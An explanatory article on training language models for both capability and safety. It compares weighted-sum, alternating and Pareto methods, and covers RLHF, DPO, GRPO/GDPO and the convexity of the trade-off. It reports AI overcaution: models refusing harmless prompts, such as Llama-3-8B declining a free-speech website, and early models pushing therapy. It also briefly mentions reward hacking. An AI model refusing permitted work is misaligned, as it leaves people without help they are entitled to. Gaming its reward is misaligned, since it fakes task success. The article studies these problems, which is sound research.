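# Alternating, weighted-sum and Pareto methods for training AI models to be both capable and safe

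## What is being traded when a model is trained for capability and safety?

Developers want a large language model to do useful work, such as answering questions, writing code and following instructions, without helping people cause harm. Training can often improve both capability and safety, but at some point a change that improves one makes the other worse, and the training procedure needs a rule for handling that tradeoff. Researchers use three families of rules. A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results into one score, which is simple but can miss some of the possible compromises. Alternation switches back and forth between training on one objective and training on the other. Pareto methods look for changes that improve both objectives at once, or for models that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on the other.

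### How training changes a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. Researchers who train models with rewards call this rule a policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y|x)$. A loss is a number that measures how badly the policy does on some data, and the gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. One training step moves all the parameters a short way against the gradient:

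$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step, and training takes many thousands of steps. The two objectives have separate gradients, so a step that helps one may not help the other.

No formula gives the helpfulness of an answer, so developers estimate it from human judgments. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each response a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts these choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability

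$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A response that scores one point above its rival should therefore win about 73% of comparisons.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which in slightly different symbols is

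$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to the ones it learned from. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this reliability in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a reward model to each, then trained policies against one reward model and graded them with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training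 samples and then diverged, with the reward model used in training giving the higher scores. They set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and thought the penalty might have been unnecessary at that size.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It works on a fixed file of response pairs and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

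This loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, more than that of the rejected one. DPO needs much less compute than RLHF because the policy does not have to generate new responses during training.

### Two scores at once

Let $h(\theta)$ stand for a model's helpfulness or task accuracy and $s(\theta)$ for its safety, both averaged over many prompts. The problem is then

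$$\max_\theta \; \big(h(\theta),\, s(\theta)\big)$$

Pairs of scores have no natural order, so "maximize" needs a definition. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen et al., 2019) gives the commonly used definition. Model $a$ dominates model $b$ if $h(a) \geq h(b)$ and $s(a) \geq s(b)$, with at least one inequality strict. A model is Pareto-optimal if no achievable model dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of score pairs of all Pareto-optimal models. The ideal point consists of the best achievable $h$ and the best achievable $s$, and no single model reaches it when the objectives conflict.

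*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models whose parameters are public. The table below shows four of them on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless prompts that look dangerous. The table restates the audit's error rates so that higher is better in both columns.

| Model | Harmless prompts not refused ($h$) | Toxic prompts without an unsafe answer ($s$) | Dominated by |
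|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.20% | 99.84% | none of the other three |
| Falcon3-7B | 90.53% | 100.00% | none of the other three |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 99.74% | 70.29% | none of the other three |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.88% | 99.70% | Qwen-2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B |

Someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to pick Llama-3-8B. The choice among the other models depends on how much the user values safety. Moving from Qwen-2.5-7B to DeepSeek-R1-7B raises $h$ by half a percentage point and lowers $s$ by almost thirty. Few people would accept that trade, but dominance alone does not rule it out. The ideal point for this group is (99.74%, 100%). The three undominated models may not be strictly Pareto-optimal, because a model that nobody has trained yet could beat them. Every front found by experiment is an approximation for the same reason.

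Researchers often compare training methods by the hypervolume of the set of models each method produces. With two objectives, this is the area covering all the score pairs that at least one model in the set matches or beats, measured from a reference point worse than every model in the comparison. With $h = 80$, $s = 60$ as the reference point for the table, the three undominated models together cover about 772 square points, and Qwen-2.5-7B alone covers 765. A single good all-round model can supply nearly the whole hypervolume, so a high value is weak evidence that a method offers a choice of compromises. The hypervolume also depends on the reference point. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) sets it a tenth of the range below the worst score on each objective across all the methods it compares. Under that convention, hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable.

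### How experiments measure each side

The most direct measure of capability is accuracy on tasks with known answers, such as exam questions or programming problems. Other measures are the average score from a helpfulness reward model and the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Conventions for ties differ. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) counts only strict wins, so the win rates of two competing models may add up to less than 100%.

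Safety has its own reward models, which score harmlessness, though some projects instead train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Experimenters also measure how often a model answers harmful prompts unsafely. A model that refuses everything would score zero on this measure, so a fair test also needs to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two safety-training methods that left models about equally resistant to harmful requests. On 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic, one model refused 66% and the other 99%. The base model, before either kind of safety training, refused 53%.

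Frequent refusal does not guarantee safety. Across the 21 models in their audit, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and unsafe answers ($r = -0.032$). Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. Three of the four models in the table above score over 99% on $s$, which leaves little room to tell training methods apart on that measure. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that over-refusal benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench mainly judge each prompt separately, so they miss cases where a harmless rewording turns an answer into a refusal.

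Most of the training experiments use three human preference datasets. For one of them, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues paid annotators to chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, the annotators asked for assistance and picked the more helpful response, producing about 118,000 comparisons. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, producing about 44,000.

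The other two collections come from Peking University. For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators ranked the same responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, producing 361,903 comparison pairs for each. A successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), has 166,800 comparisons and labels harm by 19 categories and three levels of severity. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) established the usual way of using such double rankings, which is to train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmlessness.

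The prompts in BeaverTails come from red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures. "Helpfulness" in that dataset therefore often means how well a response serves a dubious request. Under its annotation rules, accurate, step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine count as both helpful and extremely harmful. Helpfulness and safety conflict more sharply in such scores than in ordinary use. The labels are also noisy, since annotators agreed on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness ones.

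In these experiments, "capability" usually means the helpfulness of a fairly small model's chat responses, as scored by a reward model, and seldom means skill at mathematics or programming. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) has a typical set-up, using a 10,000-item version of PKU-SafeRLHF for a 7-billion-parameter model and HH-RLHF for an 8-billion-parameter one. Sometimes the reward models that label the training data also grade the results, as in the synthetic experiments of *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), which relabel part of BeaverTails with two public reward models. This tests the optimization method cleanly but gives little evidence of whether people would agree with the scores.

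Model size matters when extending these results to capability more broadly. Bai and colleagues tested accuracy on standard language tasks before and after RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their small models got markedly worse, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved without worked examples and stayed about the same with them. They warn that doing alignment research only on small models could be misleading.

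### Where the conflict comes from

Yuan and colleagues discuss a request for the electrical details needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The request could come from a fireworks technician or from someone building a bomb. If a model refuses, it is safe but doesn't help the technician. If it supplies every figure, it helps both people equally. It can also answer in part, by naming the relevant safety standards and offering a circuit template with no numbers in it. OpenAI's o3 answered fully when the request was worded neutrally, but refused when a more suspicious wording asked for the same information. GPT-5, a later model, gave the partial answer.

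The paper's rubric scores helpfulness from 1 to 4. A bare refusal gets 1 and a partial answer with concrete alternatives gets 3. A full answer would get 4, though the paper leaves unsafe responses out of its helpfulness averages. The partial answer dominates the refusal because it is just as safe and more helpful, so a model loses nothing by learning to give it. Moving from the partial to the full answer does trade safety for helpfulness, because the figures that make the full answer useful also make it dangerous. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) makes the general point that the prompt itself limits which combinations of rewards any response can reach.

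Training on one prompt can also conflict with training on another, because the same parameters produce the answers to both. A training step that makes a model more likely to refuse dangerous requests can also make it more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. Llama-3-8B, for instance, declined to help a user create a website for debate about freedom of speech. Early models at Anthropic similarly recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to their data. Refusing is easy to learn, and because annotators in the harmlessness conversations had always picked the worse response, the data never showed what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. At least some of the apparent trade-off therefore came from how the team had collected its examples.

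Reward models show the same tension. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one of the two datasets did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture of both did well, and larger ones did better still. But *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained on mixtures often fell well short of those trained for a single objective. It also found that the two goals overlap, in that reward models trained for harmlessness did better than those trained for helpfulness on tests that penalize responses that look helpful but are imprecise.

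Helpfulness and safety often rise together during training. When Ji and colleagues trained three Alpaca models on PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the new versions beat the originals in about 87% of comparisons on helpfulness and in 87% to 94% on harmlessness. OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse, and the other learned to give the safest useful answer. Human reviewers rated 90% of the second model's responses safe, against 87% for the first, and found the second more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first more helpful in 30%. These results are consistent with a trade-off, because a model that starts well short of the Pareto front can improve on both scores. It has to lose on one score to gain on the other only when it reaches the front.

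The data can partly show, before training begins, whether two objectives will conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, computed a conflict rate, the share of response pairs on which two objectives favour different responses. In one dataset with human labels, helpfulness and correctness conflicted on under 3% of pairs, and training improved both at every weighting tested. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77%, and no weighting improved both. The forecast failed on a second dataset, labelled by GPT-4, where the data suggested broad agreement but the second objective got worse in every run. Much of that decline came from the answers becoming very long and repetitive. Blocking repetition while the same models wrote their answers raised the scores on both objectives.

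## What can a weighted sum find, and what does it miss?

To use a weighted sum, the developer chooses a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and trains the model to maximize

$$J_w(\theta) = w\,h(\theta) + (1-w)\,s(\theta)$$

Training then works as it would for one objective. This simplicity has made weighted sums the default in multi-task learning, which trains one model for several tasks at once.

Suppose we plot each achievable model as a point, with $h$ on the horizontal axis and $s$ on the vertical axis. All points with the same $J_w$ lie on a straight line with slope $-w/(1-w)$, and lines further up and to the right have higher values. Maximizing $J_w$ therefore means sliding the line up and to the right, without tilting it, until it is about to leave the achievable set. The last point it touches is the model that the weight selects.

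Since the weight sets the tilt of the line, it works as an exchange rate. At $w = 0.5$, one point of helpfulness is worth one point of safety. At $w = 0.8$, it is worth four. Among the four models from Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, DeepSeek-R1-7B has the highest weighted sum only if $w$ is above 0.982, and Falcon3-7B only if $w$ is below 0.018. Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest sum at every weight in between, and Llama-3-8B never does because it is dominated.

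### What the method guarantees

Any model that maximizes $J_w$ with both weights positive is Pareto-optimal. If some $\theta'$ dominated a maximizer $\theta^*$, then multiplying the two inequalities that define dominance by $w$ and $1-w$ and adding them would give $J_w(\theta') > J_w(\theta^*)$, which contradicts $\theta^*$ being a maximizer. Bouyssou calls this result a "folk theorem" of multi-criteria decision making, the study of choices between options judged on several criteria.

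Both weights must be positive. At $w = 0$, training ignores helpfulness, so a model that refuses everything scores as well as an equally safe model that answers harmless questions. The proof also assumes that training finds the true maximum, but gradient training of a neural network can stop at a point that is only better than those near it. Mahapatra and Rajan (2021), in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, note that no theorem guarantees that a weighted sum will reach the intended solution from a random start.

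The converse, that every Pareto-optimal model maximizes $J_w$ for some $w$, holds when the achievable set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two achievable points stays inside the set. Every point on the edge of a convex set has a straight line through it that keeps the whole set on one side. The tilt of that line at a Pareto-optimal point gives the weight, which may be 0 or 1 at the ends of the front. The converse also holds when every loss is a convex function of the parameters, as in ordinary linear regression, but neural network losses are not convex in general. Mahapatra and Rajan plot the front for two non-convex losses, and the weighted sum finds no solutions on the non-convex part of it.

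### A compromise that no weight selects

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, with these scores for helpfulness and safety:

$$A = (0.9,\ 0.3), \qquad B = (0.55,\ 0.55), \qquad C = (0.3,\ 0.9)$$

$A$ is a detailed answer, $C$ is a very cautious one and $B$ is a compromise. None of them dominates another. Their weighted sums are

$$J_w(A) = 0.3 + 0.6w, \qquad J_w(B) = 0.55, \qquad J_w(C) = 0.9 - 0.6w$$

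$B$ beats $A$ only if $w$ is at most 0.417 and beats $C$ only if $w$ is at least 0.583. No weight meets both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects $B$.

| Weight on helpfulness | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.72 | $C$ |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | $A$ or $C$ |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.48 | $A$ |

The midpoint between $A$ and $C$ is (0.6, 0.6), which is better than $B$ on both scores. $B$ therefore lies in a non-convex region of the front, on the worse side of the line from $A$ to $C$. A sliding line reaches $A$ or $C$ last, whatever its tilt.

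When a developer raises $w$ past 0.5, the best response switches from $C$ to $A$, and safety falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Finer adjustments of $w$ cannot produce anything in between. Other ways of combining the scores, such as the Chebyshev score, can select $B$. The Chebyshev score depends on the largest weighted shortfall of any objective from its best value.

### Why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced models

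Developers often train one model at each of several evenly spaced weights, hoping for an even range of compromises, but the results may be unevenly spread even when the front is convex everywhere. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, traced this to the link between the weight and the slope of the front. The weight sets the slope of the sliding line, and on a smooth front the line last touches the point where the front has that slope. A nearly straight stretch of front has almost the same slope throughout, so a narrow range of weights covers all of it. At a sharp corner, a wide range of weights selects the same point.

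The slope of the front $s = 1 - 0.9h - 0.1h^2$, with $h$ between 0 and 1, runs only from $-0.9$ to $-1.1$, so all the compromises correspond to weights between 0.474 and 0.524. A developer who tries eleven weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, gets the safest model five times and the most helpful model five times. Only $w = 0.5$ gives a compromise, at (0.5, 0.525). The audited models illustrate the sharp corner, since Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest weighted sum across 96% of the range of weights.

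A gap between two trained models can therefore mean either that the front is convex there and the developer tried too few weights, or that the front is non-convex there, as it is around $B$. The developer can find out which by trying more weights in the narrow band where the result changes. New compromises will appear in the first case but not in the second.

### When several tasks share a small network

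It is hard to determine where the fronts of large neural networks have such regions. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied a network simple enough to analyze exactly. It has two linear layers. The first turns the input into $q$ numbers, called hidden units, which all $k$ tasks share. Each task has its own output layer, which predicts a quantity from the hidden units, and the task's loss is the squared error of that prediction.

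If there are at least as many hidden units as tasks, every task can reach its lowest possible loss at the same time. The Pareto front is then a single point, and any weighting finds it. Hu and colleagues proved a similar result for a two-layer non-linear network. With $n$ training examples and $k$ tasks, $nk$ hidden units are enough to fit every training label exactly.

The theorem covers only training loss and gives each task its own output, whereas a language model produces one response that both objectives score. Even a very large language model may therefore still face a trade-off. Extra width may stop training on dangerous prompts from worsening the answers to harmless ones, but it cannot make a full answer to a dangerous request safe.

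Tasks compete when they outnumber the hidden units. Hu and colleagues analyzed the two extreme cases, $q = 1$ and $q = k-1$. With one hidden unit, the shared layer can represent only one direction, which a vector $u$ of length 1 describes. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the list of the best linear predictions for task $i$ on the training examples. The network's success on that task is

$$v_i^2, \qquad \text{where } v_i = \langle \hat{y}_i, u\rangle$$

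As $u$ ranges over all directions, the point $(v_1, \ldots, v_k)$ traces out the surface of an ellipsoid. Squaring the coordinates removes their signs, which folds the parts of the ellipsoid with different signs into the same region. There are $2^k$ combinations of signs, but $u$ and $-u$ give the same squares, so opposite combinations produce the same surface. The achievable set is therefore a union of $2^{k-1}$ surfaces, or four when there are three tasks. The case $q = k-1$ has the same structure, with the surfaces reflected.

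Where two surfaces cross, the edge of the achievable set can have a notch, like the one between two overlapping discs. With more than two objectives, the sliding line becomes a sliding plane. A weighted sum can select a point in the notch only if a plane through that point leaves the whole achievable set on one side. Such a plane would have to match the slope of both surfaces, which is impossible if they slope differently there. Hu and colleagues call this "gradient disagreement". They proved that, with one hidden unit, a weighted sum can always find the best model for any single task. The models it misses tend to be those that balance performance across tasks.

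A weighted sum can reach the whole front if the front lies on a single surface. With one hidden unit, this happens if no two of the $\hat{y}_i$ are negatively correlated, possibly after reversing the signs of some of them. Reversing signs is allowed because a network that can predict a quantity can predict its negative equally well. For $q = k-1$, the same kind of test applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products between the $\hat{y}_i$. These conditions are sufficient in general. Hu and colleagues also prove that they are necessary, but the proof relies on technical assumptions about the shape of the front, except with three tasks.

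The conditions become much harder to meet as the number of tasks grows. If the $\hat{y}_i$ come independently from a distribution symmetric around zero, the probability of passing the test for $q = 1$ is $2^{-O(k^2)}$. With two tasks, the test always succeeds, because reversing one sign turns a negative correlation into a positive one. In this linear model, a weighted sum of one capability objective and one safety objective can therefore find every Pareto-optimal trade-off. It can miss some once developers split the two objectives into several rewards, for example for correctness, brevity and different kinds of harm.

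Hu and colleagues checked the theory on SARCOS, a real robotics dataset with 40,000 training examples. They used networks with one hidden unit to predict three of its seven torques, chosen because they fail the test. They drew 100,000 random weightings and calculated the exact optimum for each. The solutions clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest, and left a large area in the centre empty. Imperfect training cannot explain the gaps, because every solution was an exact optimum.

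Two Pareto gradient methods, MGDA and MGDA-UB, did find solutions in the centre. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment from 300 random starts for each method, the solutions they plotted were again balanced. But they left out every run with an error above 1 on its worst task, which is roughly the error a model would get by always guessing the average. This removed 102 of the MGDA runs and 60 of the MGDA-UB runs, so the methods did not reliably produce good compromises. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers have found well-tuned weighted sums to do as well as specialized methods on modern non-linear networks.

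Their remedy for the missing points is to choose between two networks at random. If the system uses network $f^{(0)}$ with probability $t$ and $f^{(1)}$ otherwise, its expected loss on task $i$ is

$$t\,L_i(f^{(0)}) + (1-t)\,L_i(f^{(1)})$$

Such mixtures fill in the straight lines between achievable points, which makes the achievable set convex. On the SARCOS data, mixtures of weighted-sum solutions covered the front without gaps and dominated the gradient methods' solutions.

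In the three-response example, choosing between $A$ and $C$ with a coin toss gives average scores of (0.6, 0.6), which dominate $B$. A language model can randomize like this because it samples its responses. But each user would still receive either the detailed answer or the very cautious one. The weight also does not determine how often each appears, because at $w = 0.5$, $A$, $C$ and every mixture of the two have a weighted sum of 0.6. The developer has to set the proportions some other way.

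### Why a weight does not measure importance

A weight of 0.5 seems to treat the two objectives as equally important, but this depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying every helpfulness score by $c$ has the same effect as replacing $w$ with

$$w' = \frac{cw}{cw + 1 - w}$$

If helpfulness is scored from 0 to 10 and safety from 0 to 1, weighting each at 0.5 has the same effect as putting both on a 0-to-1 scale and giving helpfulness a weight of 0.91.

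The scale of a learned reward reflects how consistently people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer one response to another 62% of the time, the two scores should differ by about 0.5, and if they prefer it 95% of the time, by about 2.9. A reward model trained on clear-cut comparisons can therefore have more influence on a weighted sum than one trained on contested comparisons, even if the developer cares equally about both.

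In reinforcement learning, a reward's influence also depends on how much it varies among the responses that the policy produces. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes this explicit. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them with weights to get a total $r_j$ for response $j$, and then to calculate its advantage,

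$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the responses to that one prompt. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Since the total is a weighted sum, each reward influences the advantage in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation. With equal weights, a helpfulness reward with a standard deviation of 2 has ten times as much influence as a safety reward with a standard deviation of 0.2. If all the responses get the same safety reward, that reward has no influence at any weight.

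*MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that this bias toward high-variance rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. To correct the bias, the paper proposes adjusting each reward's weight according to its variance.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) identified another problem with normalizing the total. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, and the first response fails on both. If the second response passes on one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If it passes on both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of $-0.71$ and $+0.71$ in either case, so the policy gets no stronger push toward a response that passes on both rewards than toward one that passes on only one.

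Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward separately before adding them:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

It then normalizes the results across the whole training batch, so adding rewards does not make the updates larger. Before this last step, the advantages in the example are $\pm 0.71$ when the second response passes on one reward and $\pm 1.41$ when it passes on both.

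Liu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on rewards for correctness, format, length and working code, but not on safety. In one experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from $-3$ to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points.

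Normalizing each reward separately did not make the weights reliable controls. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The length reward was much easier to earn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of answers over the limit on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. One likely reason is that once nearly every response is short enough, the length reward hardly varies, so its weight matters little.

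Changing the length reward worked better than changing its weight. When Liu and colleagues gave the reward only to correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the new reward's weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a developer would expect.

Normalization also makes training push harder against an unsafe response when such responses are rare, even though the developer has not changed the weight. Suppose a policy writes 16 responses and a pass-or-fail safety reward marks one as unsafe. GDPO gives that response a safety advantage of $-3.75$. If eight of the 16 are unsafe, each gets only $-0.97$. With a continuous reward, the same calculation can magnify trivial differences between responses that are about equally safe.

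Correlated rewards cause a further distortion. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when rewards rise and fall together, they strengthen each other's influence on the combined advantage. If a developer rewards both helpfulness and correctness, which usually agree, a single safety reward with the same nominal weight as each of them will have less influence. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) instead adjusts each weight according to how close the policy is to mastering that reward, and GDPO is the special case with no adjustment.

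SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using GDPO to train a model with 688 billion parameters, with safety prompts added in the later stages of reinforcement learning. The report does not compare GDPO with GRPO, so it does not show whether GDPO improved the balance between capability and safety. It mentions combining only a task reward and a format reward. Safety is trained through a separate group of prompts, so the balance also depends on how many of those prompts the developers include.

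Normalizing the rewards puts them on a common scale, but GDPO still adds them with fixed weights. Suppose a policy samples $A$, $B$ and $C$ once each. The average score is 0.583 for both helpfulness and safety, and $B$ is slightly below it on both. $B$'s combined advantage before batch normalization is $-0.11$ for every weight $w$, so this group of responses pushes the policy away from $B$, the compromise.

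## Is the trade-off curve of a language model non-convex?

Papers that propose new alignment methods often reject weighted sums for missing non-convex regions of the Pareto front. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that a sum with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts", and adjusts the weights during training instead.

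The theorem is correct, as response $B$ showed. But it counts against weighted sums for language models only if the fronts of language models have non-convex regions, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Lu, Wang and colleagues infer it from the fact that the scores depend on the parameters in a highly non-linear, non-convex way. That dependence does not determine the shape of the front. Suppose a policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives response $A$ with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and $C$ otherwise. Its average scores are

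$$h = 0.3 + 0.6\,\sigma(\theta), \qquad s = 0.9 - 0.6\,\sigma(\theta)$$

Neither score is a concave function of $\theta$. Yet $h + s = 1.2$ whatever $\theta$ is, so the front is a straight line.

### Why average scores can be mixed

A language model samples its responses, so its helpfulness on a prompt is an average over everything it might write:

$$h(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r_1(x,y)$$

Safety has the same form, with $r_2$ in place of $r_1$. Take any two policies $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$, and let a third give each response the probability $t\,\pi_a(y|x) + (1-t)\,\pi_b(y|x)$. These probabilities add up to 1, so the third policy is valid, and its scores lie on the straight line between those of the first two. Averaging over many prompts does not change this. The achievable set is therefore convex, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum for some weight.

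With only the responses $A$, $B$ and $C$, the achievable set is a triangle, and its front is the side from $A$ to $C$. $B$ is no longer Pareto-optimal, because the half-and-half mixture of $A$ and $C$ dominates it. Any other model in a non-convex region also has a mixture that dominates it.

Lu, Wang and colleagues cite *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) for the limitation of weighted sums, but the survey restricts that limitation to deterministic policies, which always act the same way in the same situation. The survey finds only one setting that requires the full set of Pareto-optimal trade-offs, where the user wants several policies to choose from, may combine the scores non-linearly, and rules out randomizing. If policies may randomize, the policies that maximize weighted sums are enough, because mixtures of them supply the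 rest.

The survey's example is an agent that repeatedly chooses between actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Tossing a coin between the first two earns an average of 1.5 per step on each objective, which beats the third. A deterministic agent can also beat the third action by alternating between the first two, provided each step's rewards count for more than half as much as those of the step before.

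In the survey's mixtures, one policy is chosen at the start and kept throughout, whereas a trained network usually randomizes at every step. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the scores of policies that randomize at every step also form a convex set. Researchers had believed for over a decade that this set was irregular. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, showed that for tasks with a fixed number of steps, the set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, and that every Pareto-optimal policy can be found using positive weights if policies may randomize.

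Two other papers describe the front exactly. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) covers tasks in which later rewards count for less, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) covers tasks judged by their long-run average cost. In both cases the corners of the front are deterministic policies, and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state (in the first case, for almost all problems). Randomizing in that state produces every point on the edge between them.

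If we treat each prompt as a state, neighbouring corners are policies that answer one prompt differently. A language model can therefore mix without tossing coins, by giving detailed answers to some prompts and cautious ones to others. Suppose that on prompt $x$ the detailed answer is $a_x$ more helpful than the cautious one and $b_x$ less safe. A weighted sum then selects the detailed answer when

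$$\frac{b_x}{a_x} < \frac{w}{1-w}$$

As $w$ rises, the policy switches to detailed answers one prompt at a time, starting where detail reduces safety least. With thousands of varied prompts, the front becomes a chain of very short segments, and even a deterministic policy can get close to any point on it. This is also better than choosing by coin toss, because the detailed answers go to the prompts where they do the least harm.

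### What the KL penalty adds

If the trade-off curve is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the weighted sum at some weight, but other policies may maximize it too. All policies on a straight edge of the curve have the same weighted sum at one weight, and any other weight selects a corner. Qiu and colleagues consider this a defect of weighted sums even when policies may randomize. Lu, Herman and Yu add that a tiny error in the weight is enough to send training to a corner.

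The KL penalty used in RLHF removes this problem. Define the two penalized objectives for a prompt as

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r_i(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad i = 1, 2$$

The first term is linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so each $J_i$ is strictly concave. Their weighted sum is the usual RLHF objective with the combined reward $r_w = w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_2$. To find its maximum, define

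$$\pi_w(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_w}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z_w$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$w J_1(\pi) + (1-w) J_2(\pi) = \beta \log Z_w - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)$$

The last term is zero if $\pi = \pi_w$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_w$ is the only optimum. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same formula for reinforcement learning in general, with the previous round's policy as the reference.

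Because both objectives are concave, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the weighted sum for some $w$. Each $w$ has only one optimum, so sweeping $w$ from 0 to 1 finds every Pareto-optimal policy. The optimum also changes smoothly with $w$. Lu, Herman and Yu proved a matching result for multi-step tasks, using any strongly concave bonus, such as one that rewards randomness in the policy's actions.

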